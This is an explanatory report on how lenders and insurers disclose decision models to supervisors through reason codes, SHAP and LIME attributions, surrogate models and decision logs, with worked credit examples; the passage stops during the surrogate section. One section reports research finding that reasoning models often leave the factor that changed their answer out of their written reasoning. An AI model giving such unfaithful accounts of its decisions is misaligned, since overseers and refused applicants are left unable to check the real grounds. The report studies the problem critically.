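# Layered disclosure of AI models to supervisors: reason codes, surrogate explanations, counterfactuals and signed decision logs

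## Why supervisors examine decision models they do not hold

Lenders, insurers and other firms use statistical and AI models to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs and whether to pay a claim. Public authorities have to check that these firms treat people lawfully, often without a copy of the model. Layered disclosure means a firm gives the authority evidence about its model in graded steps, from written summaries up to the model itself, so the authority can run at least some of its tests without holding the model. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from consumer credit.

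A supervisor is a public authority that examines firms that run decision models, such as a bank examiner, an insurance regulator or one of the market surveillance authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act. Supervisors want explanations partly to protect firms' solvency and partly to protect their customers. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, says that when nobody can explain a model, an insurer may underprice its risks without noticing and unlawful discrimination may go undetected. It adds that a supervisor is unlikely to trust results it cannot understand.

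### From application to decision

A decision model is a model whose output decides, or helps decide, a person's case. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. In lending, the inputs are facts such as income, debts and missed payments, and the estimate is a score, usually the chance that the applicant will default. The lender compares the score with a threshold and approves or refuses the application.

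The weights are the learned numbers that, together with the code, fix what the model outputs. A toy credit model might have three of them:

*z* = −3.0 + 2.5 × (debt payments ÷ income) + 0.5 × (missed payments)

chance of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

An applicant who spends a fifth of her income on debt and has missed one payment gets *z* = −3.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −2.0, which is an 11.9% chance of default. Without the missed payment, *z* falls to −2.5 and the chance to 7.6%. Anyone who holds these three weights can see what raises or lowers the predicted chance of default. Managers choose the threshold separately, and raising it from 10% to 12% would turn this applicant's refusal into an approval without changing any of the weights.

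From here on, the example is an invented lender that makes unsecured personal loans. It refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeds 10%. Its model has many thousands of weights, so nobody can read it the way they can read the toy model. In one quarter, the lender receives 10,000 applications, 1,000 from people in group A and 9,000 from people in group B. The groups differ in a legally protected trait. The lender approves 600 applicants from group A and 7,200 from group B, and refuses the other 2,200.

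An American bank examiner reviewing such a model today would work from general principles, in guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April 2026 to replace their 2011 text. The guidance sets no enforceable standards and does not cover generative or agentic AI. That same month, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

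### Fairness: different treatment and unequal outcomes

Two quite different complaints go by the name of unfairness, and they need different evidence.

One complaint is that the firm treated a person differently because of a protected trait, which US credit law calls disparate treatment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids it on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules* gives the example of a lender that relaxes its standards for a nonminority applicant but not for a similarly situated minority applicant. Disparate treatment does not require a conscious intent to discriminate. Suppose the invented lender's model took group as an input, and the same file scored 9% with "B" in that field and 12% with "A".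 The group B applicant would get the loan and the group A applicant would not, solely because of their group. A lender that leaves the field out still commits disparate treatment if it adopts a neutral criterion as a stand-in for the trait (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026).

The other complaint is about disparity, a difference between two groups in an outcome such as the approval rate. The invented lender approves 60% of applicants in group A and 80% in group B, a disparity of 20 percentage points. That figure alone does not show the cause. Group A applicants may have more debt, or the model may rely on a factor that correlates with group membership but predicts default poorly.

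Either complaint can be true without the other. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 group A applicants met the standard that the lender applies to group B, but the lender held group A to a tougher standard and approved only 800. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 80%, so there would be no disparity, but the lender would still have refused 100 people because of their group.

How much a disparity matters in law depends on the product and the place, and in the United States this changed in 2026. Regulation B had long allowed claims of disparate impact, which *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes as liability for policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. In April, the CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), taking the position that the Act (ECOA) does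 not authorize such claims. The Supreme Court has accepted them under the Fair Housing Act but has never ruled on whether ECOA allows them. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to overturn the rule. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent the plaintiffs.

Unsecured personal loans fall outside the Fair Housing Act, so the invented lender is in the part of the market where the change should matter most, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026). At the state level, New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which lenders are fighting. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports their argument that the rule pushes them toward race-conscious choices. In the UK, the Information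 Commissioner's Office's *What goes into an explanation?* includes freedom from discriminatory or inequitable impacts in what a firm may need to show about fairness. Some supervisors therefore still have a use for the 20-point figure, even if a federal examiner enforcing ECOA currently does not treat it as a violation.

### Consistency: like cases and repeated runs

Consistency also means that similar cases get similar decisions, and that the same model version gives the same decision whenever it receives the same input, which is called repeatability.

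Suppose two group B applicants have the same income, debts and payment record, but one scores 8% and gets a loan while the other scores 13% and does not. Their files differ only in the kind of phone they applied from. Whether these are like cases depends on whether the phone ought to count, which is a judgement about lending that cannot be computed. A supervisor has to say which differences are relevant before it can test anything. It also has to allow for the threshold, because any cut-off will give opposite decisions to some nearly identical applicants, such as two who score 9.9% and 10.1%.

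A supervisor can test repeatability without such judgement by picking an old file, having the lender run it again through the same version of the model, and comparing the results. If the file scored 9% in March and scores 11% now, something is wrong with the records, the version control or the model. A conventional scoring model with fixed weights should pass easily. Large language models are harder to test this way because they normally draw each next word at random from the likely candidates, so, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, the output may vary even when the input stays the same.

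A lender's model can be perfectly repeatable and still treat similar cases differently. In the phone example, every rerun would give the same unequal result.

### How much of the model a supervisor can see

A firm can open its model to a supervisor to five degrees. In order of how much control the firm gives up, they are:

1. Summary documents. The firm describes the model, its purpose, its data and its controls in writing.
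2. The four artifacts: reason codes, surrogates, counterfactuals and signed decision logs. These are things the firm produces from the model or from its decisions and hands over in place of the weights.
3. Query access. The supervisor submits inputs of its own and sees the outputs, without seeing inside.
4. Inspection on the firm's premises. The supervisor's staff read the code and run the weights on the firm's machines, and leave without them.
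5. Copies of the weights. The supervisor runs the model on its own machines for as long as it keeps the copy.

Inspection on the premises and possession of a copy both count as full access.

The NAIC, the association of US state insurance commissioners, has drafted one example of these summary documents, a set of exhibits now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. In it, an insurer reports how much it uses AI, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems and the data behind its models. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, the supplement gives regulators a common way to gather evidence and is neither a certification nor a new law. Much of the content of such documents is what the ICO calls process-based explanation, an account of how the firm governs its system. A supervisor who wants an outcome-based explanation, an account of what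 happened in a particular decision, needs something closer to the cases themselves.

A reason code is a standard phrase that states a main reason for a decision, such as "debts too high for income". The hypothetical lender would attach one or more to each of its 2,200 refusals.

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate the decision model's outputs. A lender might offer a one-page table of points that reproduces most of its approvals and refusals.

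A counterfactual is a changed version of a person's inputs that would have led the decision model to a different decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote a typical example, in which an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it.

A signed decision log is a record of decisions, cryptographically signed so that later changes can be detected. An entry might include an applicant's inputs, the model version, the score, the outcome and the time.

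Query access lets the supervisor, rather than the firm, choose which inputs to test. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) describes two ways to use it. An auditor can check a precise rule by submitting pairs of inputs that differ only in a protected trait and looking for a pair with different outcomes, or can collect many answers and fit a surrogate to study. A single pair with different outcomes proves a breach, but finding none gives only statistical assurance, because no realistic number of queries covers every possible input. Suppose a supervisor draws 1,000 of the invented lender's 10,000 files for the quarter at random, runs each with the group field set to A and then to B, and sees no decision change. At 95% confidence, it can conclude that no more than 28 of the 10,000 files are affected. If the model has no group field, this test shows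 nothing about stand-ins such as postcode.

More access to a model is not better for every purpose. A log can show what the lender decided about a real applicant last March, while queries show only how the model responds today to whatever the supervisor enters.

### Why firms hold the weights back

Firms give several reasons for withholding their models, some of which are stronger against publication than against disclosure to a supervisor. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on EU data protection law, explains that a pricing model embodies a firm's data and strategy, so a competitor who copied it would get the benefit at a fraction of the cost. The same text describes gaming, where people who know how a system works adjust their behaviour to beat it. Applicants who learned that the invented lender's model ignores debts under $500 could split their borrowing accordingly.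 Each additional copy of the weights also gives intruders another chance to steal the model and probe it for weaknesses. EU law addresses some of these concerns by binding regulators' staff to professional secrecy. It also gives market surveillance authorities the power to obtain documentation, data sets and, in certain cases, the source code of high-risk systems.

Third-party ownership is a harder obstacle, because the firm may have nothing to hand over. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a model it buys from a vendor. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. US and Japanese guidance has let banks adapt their validation to the information they can get,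 but the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it.

A supervisor may also learn little from reading the weights. They explain nearly everything in the toy model, but in a deep neural network thousands or billions of them interact. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that even when a developer publishes a language model's weights, its future behaviour and its limits remain hard to assess. The weights are useful to a supervisor only if it can run the model, and it can do some of that through query access without holding them.

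The opposing worry is that a firm can choose what the supervisor sees if it doesn't disclose the model's weights. The firm writes the reason codes, fits the surrogate, picks the counterfactuals and keeps the log. Le Merrer and colleagues discuss "fairwashed" explanations, which a firm fakes to justify a discriminatory decision, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work showing that people can manipulate opaque models into giving plausible but misleading explanations. A firm can also mislead without writing anything false. Suppose the invented lender's model had turned down its 400 refused group A applicants largely because of their postcodes. The lender could report "short credit history" as the reason for every refusal, and all 400 applicants might indeed have short credit histories.

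## Reason codes as the stated grounds for a decision

Whether "short credit history" is an honest answer to 400 refused applicants depends on how the lender arrived at the phrase. Producing a reason code takes about six steps. For each refusal, the lender:

1. chooses a baseline, which is an applicant or a group of applicants to compare the refused person with;
2. computes an attribution for every input, a number that states how much the input moved the prediction away from the baseline;
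3. ranks the attributions;
4. groups inputs that describe much the same thing, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late;
5. maps each group to a phrase from a fixed list;
6. reports the leading phrases, usually no more than four.

Some lenders group the inputs before they compute anything. Two honest lenders running the same model can differ in whether or how they group inputs, and so give the same applicant different reasons.

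### The American duty to give reasons

The practice of giving no more than four reasons comes from US credit law. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces the duty to give reasons to the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and ties it to the Act's purpose of preventing discrimination. If the stated reasons did not have to be the real ones, a lender could refuse someone because of a protected trait and give a harmless reason instead.

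Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B (the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*), a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either give specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days, so some refused applicants never see a reason. Saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal policies is not enough.

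According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to credit (for example, the age of a car). The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

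Some refusals come from a fixed rule or a loan officer rather than the model. If a lender automatically turns down anyone with a bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as a reason. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses them, the stated reasons must come from the officer's review. A supervisor reading the invented lender's 2,200 refusals would therefore need to know which ones the model decided.

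For a few years the CFPB also had guidance on how the duty applies to algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify any. According to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study for the research organisation FinRegLab, the circular also reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of any approximate method they use to find the reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (CFPB, 2024) warned lenders against picking the nearest item on the official sample form when no item gave the real reason.

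The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty still applies because it comes from the Act and the regulation, which the circulars only interpreted. It also survived the 2026 rewrite of Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July according to the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. The bureau's summary of the changes, in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs, and lists no change to notices. In late August 2026 the official comment still contained every requirement described above. Lenders with complex models have the same obligation as before, but less official guidance on how to meet it.

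### Dividing a refusal among its inputs

The most common way to compute attributions uses a rule from game theory. In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a payoff among players who had earned it together. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a family of methods and a popular software package, applies his rule to a model's inputs.

One of the invented lender's refused applicants has a predicted 11% chance of default. The lender compares her with an approved applicant whose predicted chance is 6%. Their files differ in only three respects: she spends 45% of her income on debts, compared with 20% for the approved applicant; she has missed two payments, compared with none; and she has been in her job for twelve years, compared with three. The attributions must account for the gap of 5 percentage points.

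The lender runs the model on all eight mixtures of the two files:

| Facts taken from the refused applicant's file | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Debts | 11% |
| Missed payments | 9% |
| Years in job | 2% |
| Debts and missed payments | 18% |
| Debts and years in job | 7% |
| Missed payments and years in job | 5% |
| All three | 11% |

How much her debts matter depends on when they enter the calculation. Swapping them in first raises the prediction by 5 points, from 6% to 11%. Swapping them in after the missed payments raises it by 9 points, from 9% to 18%, because in this model heavy debt raises the prediction more for someone who has missed payments. Shapley's rule averages over every possible order. Three inputs can enter in six orders, in which her debts add 5, 5, 9, 6, 5 and 6 points, so their attribution is the average, +6. The same arithmetic gives +4 for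 the missed payments and −5 for the years in her job. Shapley values always add up to the gap, which here is 5 points.

In general, the attribution to input *j* is

φ*ⱼ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction when the inputs in *S* come from the applicant and the rest come from the baseline. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. For the debts, the formula gives (⅓ × 5) + (⅙ × 9) + (⅙ × 5) + (⅓ × 6) = 6.

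The number of mixtures doubles with each extra input. A model with 652 inputs, like some in the FinRegLab study, has far too many mixtures to run, so SHAP software approximates the answer. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) avoids the approximation by sorting the inputs into six blocks and swapping whole blocks, which takes 64 runs for each comparison.

### How the ranking and the baseline change the reasons

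Suppose the lender reports this applicant's top two reasons. If it ranks the attributions by signed value, from the most harmful down, it reports her debts (+6) and her missed payments (+4). If it ranks them by absolute value, her years in the job (−5) replace her missed payments as the second reason. The lender would then be telling her that it refused her partly because of a fact that counted in her favour. Since the rules allow the notice to say only "length of employment", neither she nor a supervisor could spot the mistake without seeing the signed number.

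The baseline can change the answer just as much. The official comment accepts at least two, the average of applicants who only just passed and the average of all applicants, along with any method that gives substantially similar results. The toy model, with its weights of 2.5 on debts ÷ income and 0.5 on missed payments, shows how the two can disagree. Because it simply adds its inputs up, each input's attribution, in units of *z*, is its weight times the applicant's distance from the baseline. Consider an applicant who spends 40% of his income on debts and has missed one payment, which gives him an 18.2% chance of default:

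| Baseline | Average debts ÷ income | Average missed payments | Attribution to debts | Attribution to missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | 0.30 | 0.1 | 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| All applicants | 0.15 | 0.5 | 2.5 × 0.25 = 0.63 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

Missed payments are the main reason under the first baseline, and debts are the main reason under the second. With only two inputs, the notice would list both under either baseline, but when a model has hundreds of inputs, the baseline helps determine which four appear in the notice.

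Shapley's rule does not help in choosing between baselines, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* states. The paper draws its comparison applicants from a band just above the pass mark and notes that recalibrating the model can change who falls inside the band. A refused applicant's reasons could then change even though her file had not.

A lender can also hide a factor by its choice of baseline. Suppose the invented lender compared each refused applicant in group A with an approved applicant from the same postcode. The attribution to postcode would be zero, however heavily the model relied on it, because swapping a value for an identical one doesn't change the model's output. Every step of the calculation would be correct. A supervisor who receives reason codes without the baseline therefore can't tell whether a missing factor was unimportant or the comparison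 cancelled it out.

### Grouping inputs and choosing the phrase

Complex models often spread one idea over many inputs. Blattner and colleagues give the example of past trouble with a mortgage, which might be one input in a traditional model but three in a machine learning model, for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Suppose a refusal has attributions of +3 for debts and +1.5 for each of the three late-payment inputs, and there is room to list four reasons. If each input is ranked separately, debts come first and late payments fill the other three places. Adding the late-payment attributions together gives 4.5, which puts late payments first, ahead of debts, and leaves two places for other reasons.

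Adding up attributions in this way is only an approximation, because a group's Shapley value does not generally equal the sum of its members' values, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* warns. In the worked refusal above, debts and missed payments have separate values of 6 and 4. If the lender swaps them as one block, the block adds 12 points when it goes first and 9 when it goes second, an average of 10.5 rather than 10. Half a point would rarely matter, but the difference could be larger where inputs interact strongly. Grouping also loses detail that the lender may need when it gives a reason for the refusal. For example, a high value for a block of credit card data does not show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them.

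The lender's last step is to word the reasons. The CFPB publishes a sample notice, Form C-1, and accepts its proper use as meeting the duty to state reasons. Regulation B's illustrative phrases range from fairly informative ones, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", to bare labels such as "Length of employment". Lenders can write their own phrases, but according to Blattner and colleagues, broad standard ones appeal to them because they lower regulatory risk and reveal less about how the lender underwrites. Standard phrases are also easier for applicants to understand than the names of model inputs. However, the lender may have to compress what it knows about a thousand inputs into four phrases.

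The lender could fairly easily remedy this for a supervisor. It already has the signed attributions and the table that maps inputs to phrases, and it could provide both along with the codes.

### Do the attributions pick out the right inputs?

The FinRegLab study, whose lead researchers included Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford, tested this on real credit data. The study is now dated, since its records run from 2009 to 2017 and its tools are from 2023 or earlier, but its design is still worth copying.

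The team trained several credit models on records from a credit bureau. The two complex baseline models, one built from many decision trees and the other a neural network, used hundreds of inputs, while a simpler logistic model used 44. The team then randomly sampled 3,000 applicants whose chance of default was above 10% under the tree-based model. Five companies that sell explanation tools had to identify four drivers of each refusal, the inputs most responsible for it, and the researchers ran four open-source tools to do the same.

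In the nearest-neighbour test, the researchers looked for applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named drivers and checked whether the model would accept them. If the four drivers account for the refusal, the model should refuse these applicants too. In the perturbation test, the researchers changed each of the four drivers in a favourable direction and recorded how far the predicted chance of default fell. For comparison, they ran both tests on four random inputs.

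Four of the tools ranked inputs by signed SHAP values. Three used LIME, which fits a simple model around one applicant's file. The averages were:

| How the tool picked the four drivers | Look-alikes accepted, complex models | Change in chance of default, complex models | Look-alikes accepted, logistic model | Change in chance of default, logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
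| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random inputs | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

On the complex models, signed SHAP did far better than the alternatives. The model would accept only 4% of people who matched a refused applicant on the four drivers that signed SHAP named. Matching on random inputs gave 33%, so the useful range runs from 33% down to zero, and the 4% does not mean that 96% of the reasons were correct. LIME's 28% is barely better than chance. The tools that ranked SHAP values by absolute size scored between 15% and 24%, which suggests that the ranking mistake in the worked refusal matters in practice.

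The nearest-neighbour test can accept a false reason. Suppose the invented lender's model refuses people because of their postcode, and people in those postcodes also tend to have short credit histories. If the lender names "short credit history" as the reason, the look-alikes will mostly come from those postcodes too, so the model will refuse them and the false reason will pass. The perturbation test is more likely to catch the error, because lengthening the credit history would hardly change the score. Blattner and colleagues also compared each tool's drivers with the inputs most closely correlated with them. On the complex models, the signed SHAP drivers always moved the prediction more than their correlates did, while LIME's drivers did so a little over half the time.

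The two tests sometimes rank the methods differently. On the logistic model, signed SHAP did better with the look-alikes and LIME did better with the perturbations. The study used real data with no ground truth, so it could rank the tools against each other and against random or correlated inputs, but it could not establish that any tool had found the actual principal reasons. It also could not test whether the drivers would have been translated into accurate phrases, because the credit bureau required the researchers to mask many input names.

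Good tools also gave different results from one another. Pairs of signed SHAP tools applied to the same complex model shared, on average, only 1.8 of their four drivers. Grouping the inputs into 14 broader categories, such as loan balance or credit limit, raised the average to 2.25. An applicant could therefore get a noticeably different set of reasons depending on which reputable tool the lender had bought.

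A later paper, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, addresses conflicts between measures of faithfulness, like the one between the two FinRegLab tests on the logistic model, and draws guidance from the purpose of adverse action notices. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trains 100 credit card default models from different random starting points and compares each input's SHAP value and rank across them. A supervisor could ask a firm to repeat this check. If the leading inputs change places between runs, the reasons on a notice depend partly on chance in training.

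### The objection to principal reasons

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan object to the format itself in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). An explanation that highlights a few inputs has to leave out the rest, and the firm chooses which ones to include. They argue that this gives firms considerable power over the people they refuse. Even a well-meaning firm rarely knows enough about someone's life to judge which facts would be useful to them. A short list can also mislead readers, for instance by suggesting that changing one input leaves the others unchanged. An applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise her income also resets her "length of employment" to zero.

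The law only partly limits the lender's choice of reasons. A lender may not leave out a principal reason, but which reasons count as principal depends on the baseline, and the official comment lets the lender choose from more than one baseline.

A better reply is that principal reasons were meant to disclose the grounds of a decision so that people can catch errors and discrimination, not to show applicants how to get approved. A fact can matter for that purpose even if the applicant can't change it. The FinRegLab results fit this reading, since changing the four drivers seldom turned a refusal into an approval. Still, many applicants will take the reasons as advice whatever their legal purpose, and the objection seems right on that point.

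This objection has less force when the reader is a supervisor. A supervisor is not limited to four phrases, so it can ask for every signed attribution and require the lender to fix its baseline and groupings before the quarter begins. That removes most of the lender's room to choose which inputs to highlight. Even so, a list with one number per input cannot show the effect of inputs in combination. In the worked refusal, the applicant's debts alone add 5 points and her missed payments alone add 3, but together they add 12. Shapley's rule splits the extra 4 points evenly between the two inputs, so the list does not show that those points come from the combination. An examiner can use the list to decide where to look next, but it is not a full account of how the model reached its decision.

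### Reasons that a language model gives for itself

If the decision model is a language model, the lender could ask it why it refused someone, but the answer should not serve as a reason code without a separate test. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026 and the questions had nothing to do with credit, so the rates may be quite different for a current model reading loan files. Still, Regulation B forbids this kind of failure, in which a fluent explanation omits the factor that changed the outcome. A lender could check a stated reason by changing the fact it names and running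 the file again, much as in the perturbation test. Alternatively, it could compute the attributions separately and use a language model only to put them into words. The prompt in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) works this way, and it shows that the wording step also needs supervision. The prompt supplies the top three inputs by absolute SHAP value, which can include a fact that helped the applicant. It also includes the person's protected traits, which the decision model never used, and asks for a narrative tailored to that person.

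## Surrogate models that describe a more complex model

Reason codes and attributions describe one refusal at a time. An examiner who held all 2,200 sets from the invented lender would still have no rule to run on the next applicant's file. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) makes the same point about SHAP, which returns numbers about a single case that nobody can apply to a case it has not yet explained. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the decision model, so it is a rule that anyone can run on any file.

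A surrogate also differs from a simple model that makes the decisions itself, though the two can look identical. A lender could fit a small decision tree to the repayment records of past borrowers and use it to approve loans. Anyone who reads that tree can see exactly why an applicant was rejected. Or the lender could fit a small tree to the outputs of its complex model and give the tree to its supervisor, while still using the complex model to decide. That tree is a surrogate, and when its output for an applicant differs from the complex model's, the lender follows the complex model.

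A surrogate model can be global, approximating the whole of the more complex model, or local, approximating it near a single case (*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, 2025).

### Global surrogates

To make a global surrogate, the invented lender would:

1. choose a set of files, such as the quarter's 10,000 applications;
2. run the decision model on each file and record the score or the decision;
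3. fix the surrogate's form and maximum size, such as a tree with eight end points or a linear rule with five inputs;
4. search for the surrogate of that form that best reproduces the recorded outputs;
5. compare the surrogate with the decision model on files kept out of the search.

The fourth step needs a definition of "best". For a tree that imitates decisions, the lender can minimise

(share of files on which the tree and the decision model disagree) + λ × (number of end points)

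where λ is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, an extra end point has to remove at least one percentage point of disagreement, or 100 of the 10,000 files. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses this objective to build small decision models, with real outcomes in place of the complex model's decisions.

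For a linear rule that imitates scores, the usual objective is the average squared difference

average of [ *f*(*x*) − (β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + … + β*ₖxₖ*) ]²

where *f*(*x*) is the decision model's score, the *x*'s are the few inputs the rule may use, and the β's are its coefficients.

A supervisor with query access can carry out these steps itself. Le Merrer and colleagues, who write mainly about French law, expect a court to give such a surrogate little weight as evidence, because it is a model of the model, built from inputs the auditor made up. They think a single pair of conflicting answers is easier to use in a prosecution.

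### Local surrogates and LIME

LIME, which the FinRegLab study tested as a source of reason codes, is the best-known local method. Its full name is local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It starts from one applicant's file and generates many altered versions of it. The decision model scores each version, and each gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real file. LIME then fits a linear rule *g* by minimising

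Σ *w*(*z*) × [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) ]² + (a penalty for each input that *g* uses)

where *z* runs over the altered files and *w*(*z*) is the weight. The penalty keeps the rule short.

The toy model shows what comes out. One applicant there spent 20% of her income on debts and had missed one payment, which gave her an 11.9% chance of default. If the altered files stay close to hers, LIME returns roughly this rule:

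chance of default ≈ 11.9% + 0.26 points for each extra 1% of income spent on debts + 5.2 points for each extra missed payment

The same method gives slopes of about 0.63 and 12.5 points near an applicant with a 50% chance of default, because the toy model's curve is steeper there. Both rules correctly describe the same model, each near the applicant it was built for.

Selbæk and Hammer convert a LIME slope into an attribution by multiplying it by the applicant's distance from the average. If the average applicant spends 15% of income on debts, this applicant's debts get 0.26 × 5 = 1.3 points.

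LIME's user has to choose how to alter the files, how fast the weights shrink with distance from the original, and how many inputs to keep, and each choice can change the rule. In the FinRegLab tests on complex models, the drivers identified using LIME did barely better than random ones. Even 2,200 local rules don't describe how the lender treats group A as a whole, so a supervisor who wants to know that needs a global surrogate.

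### Banning complex models or constraining their surrogates

A supervisor could use a surrogate both to learn about a lender's model and to set rules for the lender. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) work out in *Unpacking the Black Box* when setting rules this way is better than banning complex models. The current version is from May 2024, and Spiess's RePEc page lists it as a working paper.

The paper treats supervision as a game between a principal (the supervisor) and an agent (the lender). The lender wants the most accurate predictions. The supervisor wants accuracy and something else, such as a smaller gap between groups. The decision model is too complex for the supervisor to take in, so the supervisor sees only a projection of it, the linear surrogate that fits best on a few chosen inputs. The supervisor moves first and names those inputs and the surrogate's required coefficients.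 The lender may then use any model whose surrogate has those coefficients.

The lender's best response is to comply on the part that the supervisor can see and please itself on the rest:

final model = required linear rule + (lender's preferred model − the surrogate of that model)

The bracket contains everything the surrogate misses, and the constraint does not touch it.

The supervisor's other option is to allow only linear rules on a few inputs. The surrogate and the model are then the same, and the supervisor controls all of it, but the lender loses any information in the other inputs.

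Let ℓ(*x*) be the prediction that the lender would prefer for an applicant and *s*(*x*) the one that the supervisor would prefer. For the supervisor, a complex model with a constrained surrogate is better than a simple model exactly when

min over β of average [ ℓ(*x*) − *s*(*x*) − β·*x*ₑ ]² < min over β of average [ *s*(*x*) − β·*x*ₘ ]²

where *x*ₑ are the surrogate's inputs and *x*ₘ are the inputs that a simple model could use. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the surrogate can't capture. The right side is what the supervisor loses if it insists on a simple model, even one built entirely to its own taste. So complexity is worth allowing when the disagreement is easier to describe than a good credit model is. An objection to the use of postcodes might take one number to describe, while a good credit model might need hundreds of inputs. A ban is the better choice if the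 disagreement is large and too tangled for a few coefficients, or if a short linear rule predicts nearly as well as anything else.

Some disagreements between a lender and its supervisor require no constraint on the lender's model if the model is fully flexible. Suppose they agree on how risky each applicant is, but the supervisor cares more about applicants with short credit histories. A fully flexible model can be accurate for applicants with short and long histories, whereas a simple model has to compromise between the two groups, and the lender will choose the compromise that suits its own mix of customers.

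### General and targeted explainers

The supervisor still has to choose the surrogate's inputs. Most explanation tools are designed to reproduce as much of the model's overall behaviour as possible. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess call such a tool an agnostic explainer, and this report calls it a general explainer. They prove that a targeted explainer, which uses the inputs that best describe the suspected disagreement ℓ − *s*, serves the supervisor at least as well and usually better.

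To see why, suppose the invented lender's model depended on only two facts: whether an applicant has missed a payment, and whether she lives in one of a few listed postcodes. All 250 applicants from those postcodes belong to group A.

| Applicants | Number | Predicted chance of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, other postcode | 7,800 | 6% | Approve |
| No missed payment, listed postcode | 200 | 11% | Refuse |
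| Missed payment, other postcode | 1,950 | 16% | Refuse |
| Missed payment, listed postcode | 50 | 21% | Refuse |

A fifth of each group has missed a payment, which accounts for 1,800 refusals in group B and 200 in group A. The postcode accounts for the other 200 refusals, all in group A, which produce the entire 20-point disparity.

If the surrogate can use only one input, the general explainer selects missed payments, which account for 96% of the variation in scores. The resulting surrogate predicts 6.1% for people with no missed payment and 16.1% for everyone else, and it matches the model's decision on 98% of files. It would also approve 80% of each group, so an examiner who studied it would find no disparity. A lender that ignored postcodes could have the same surrogate.

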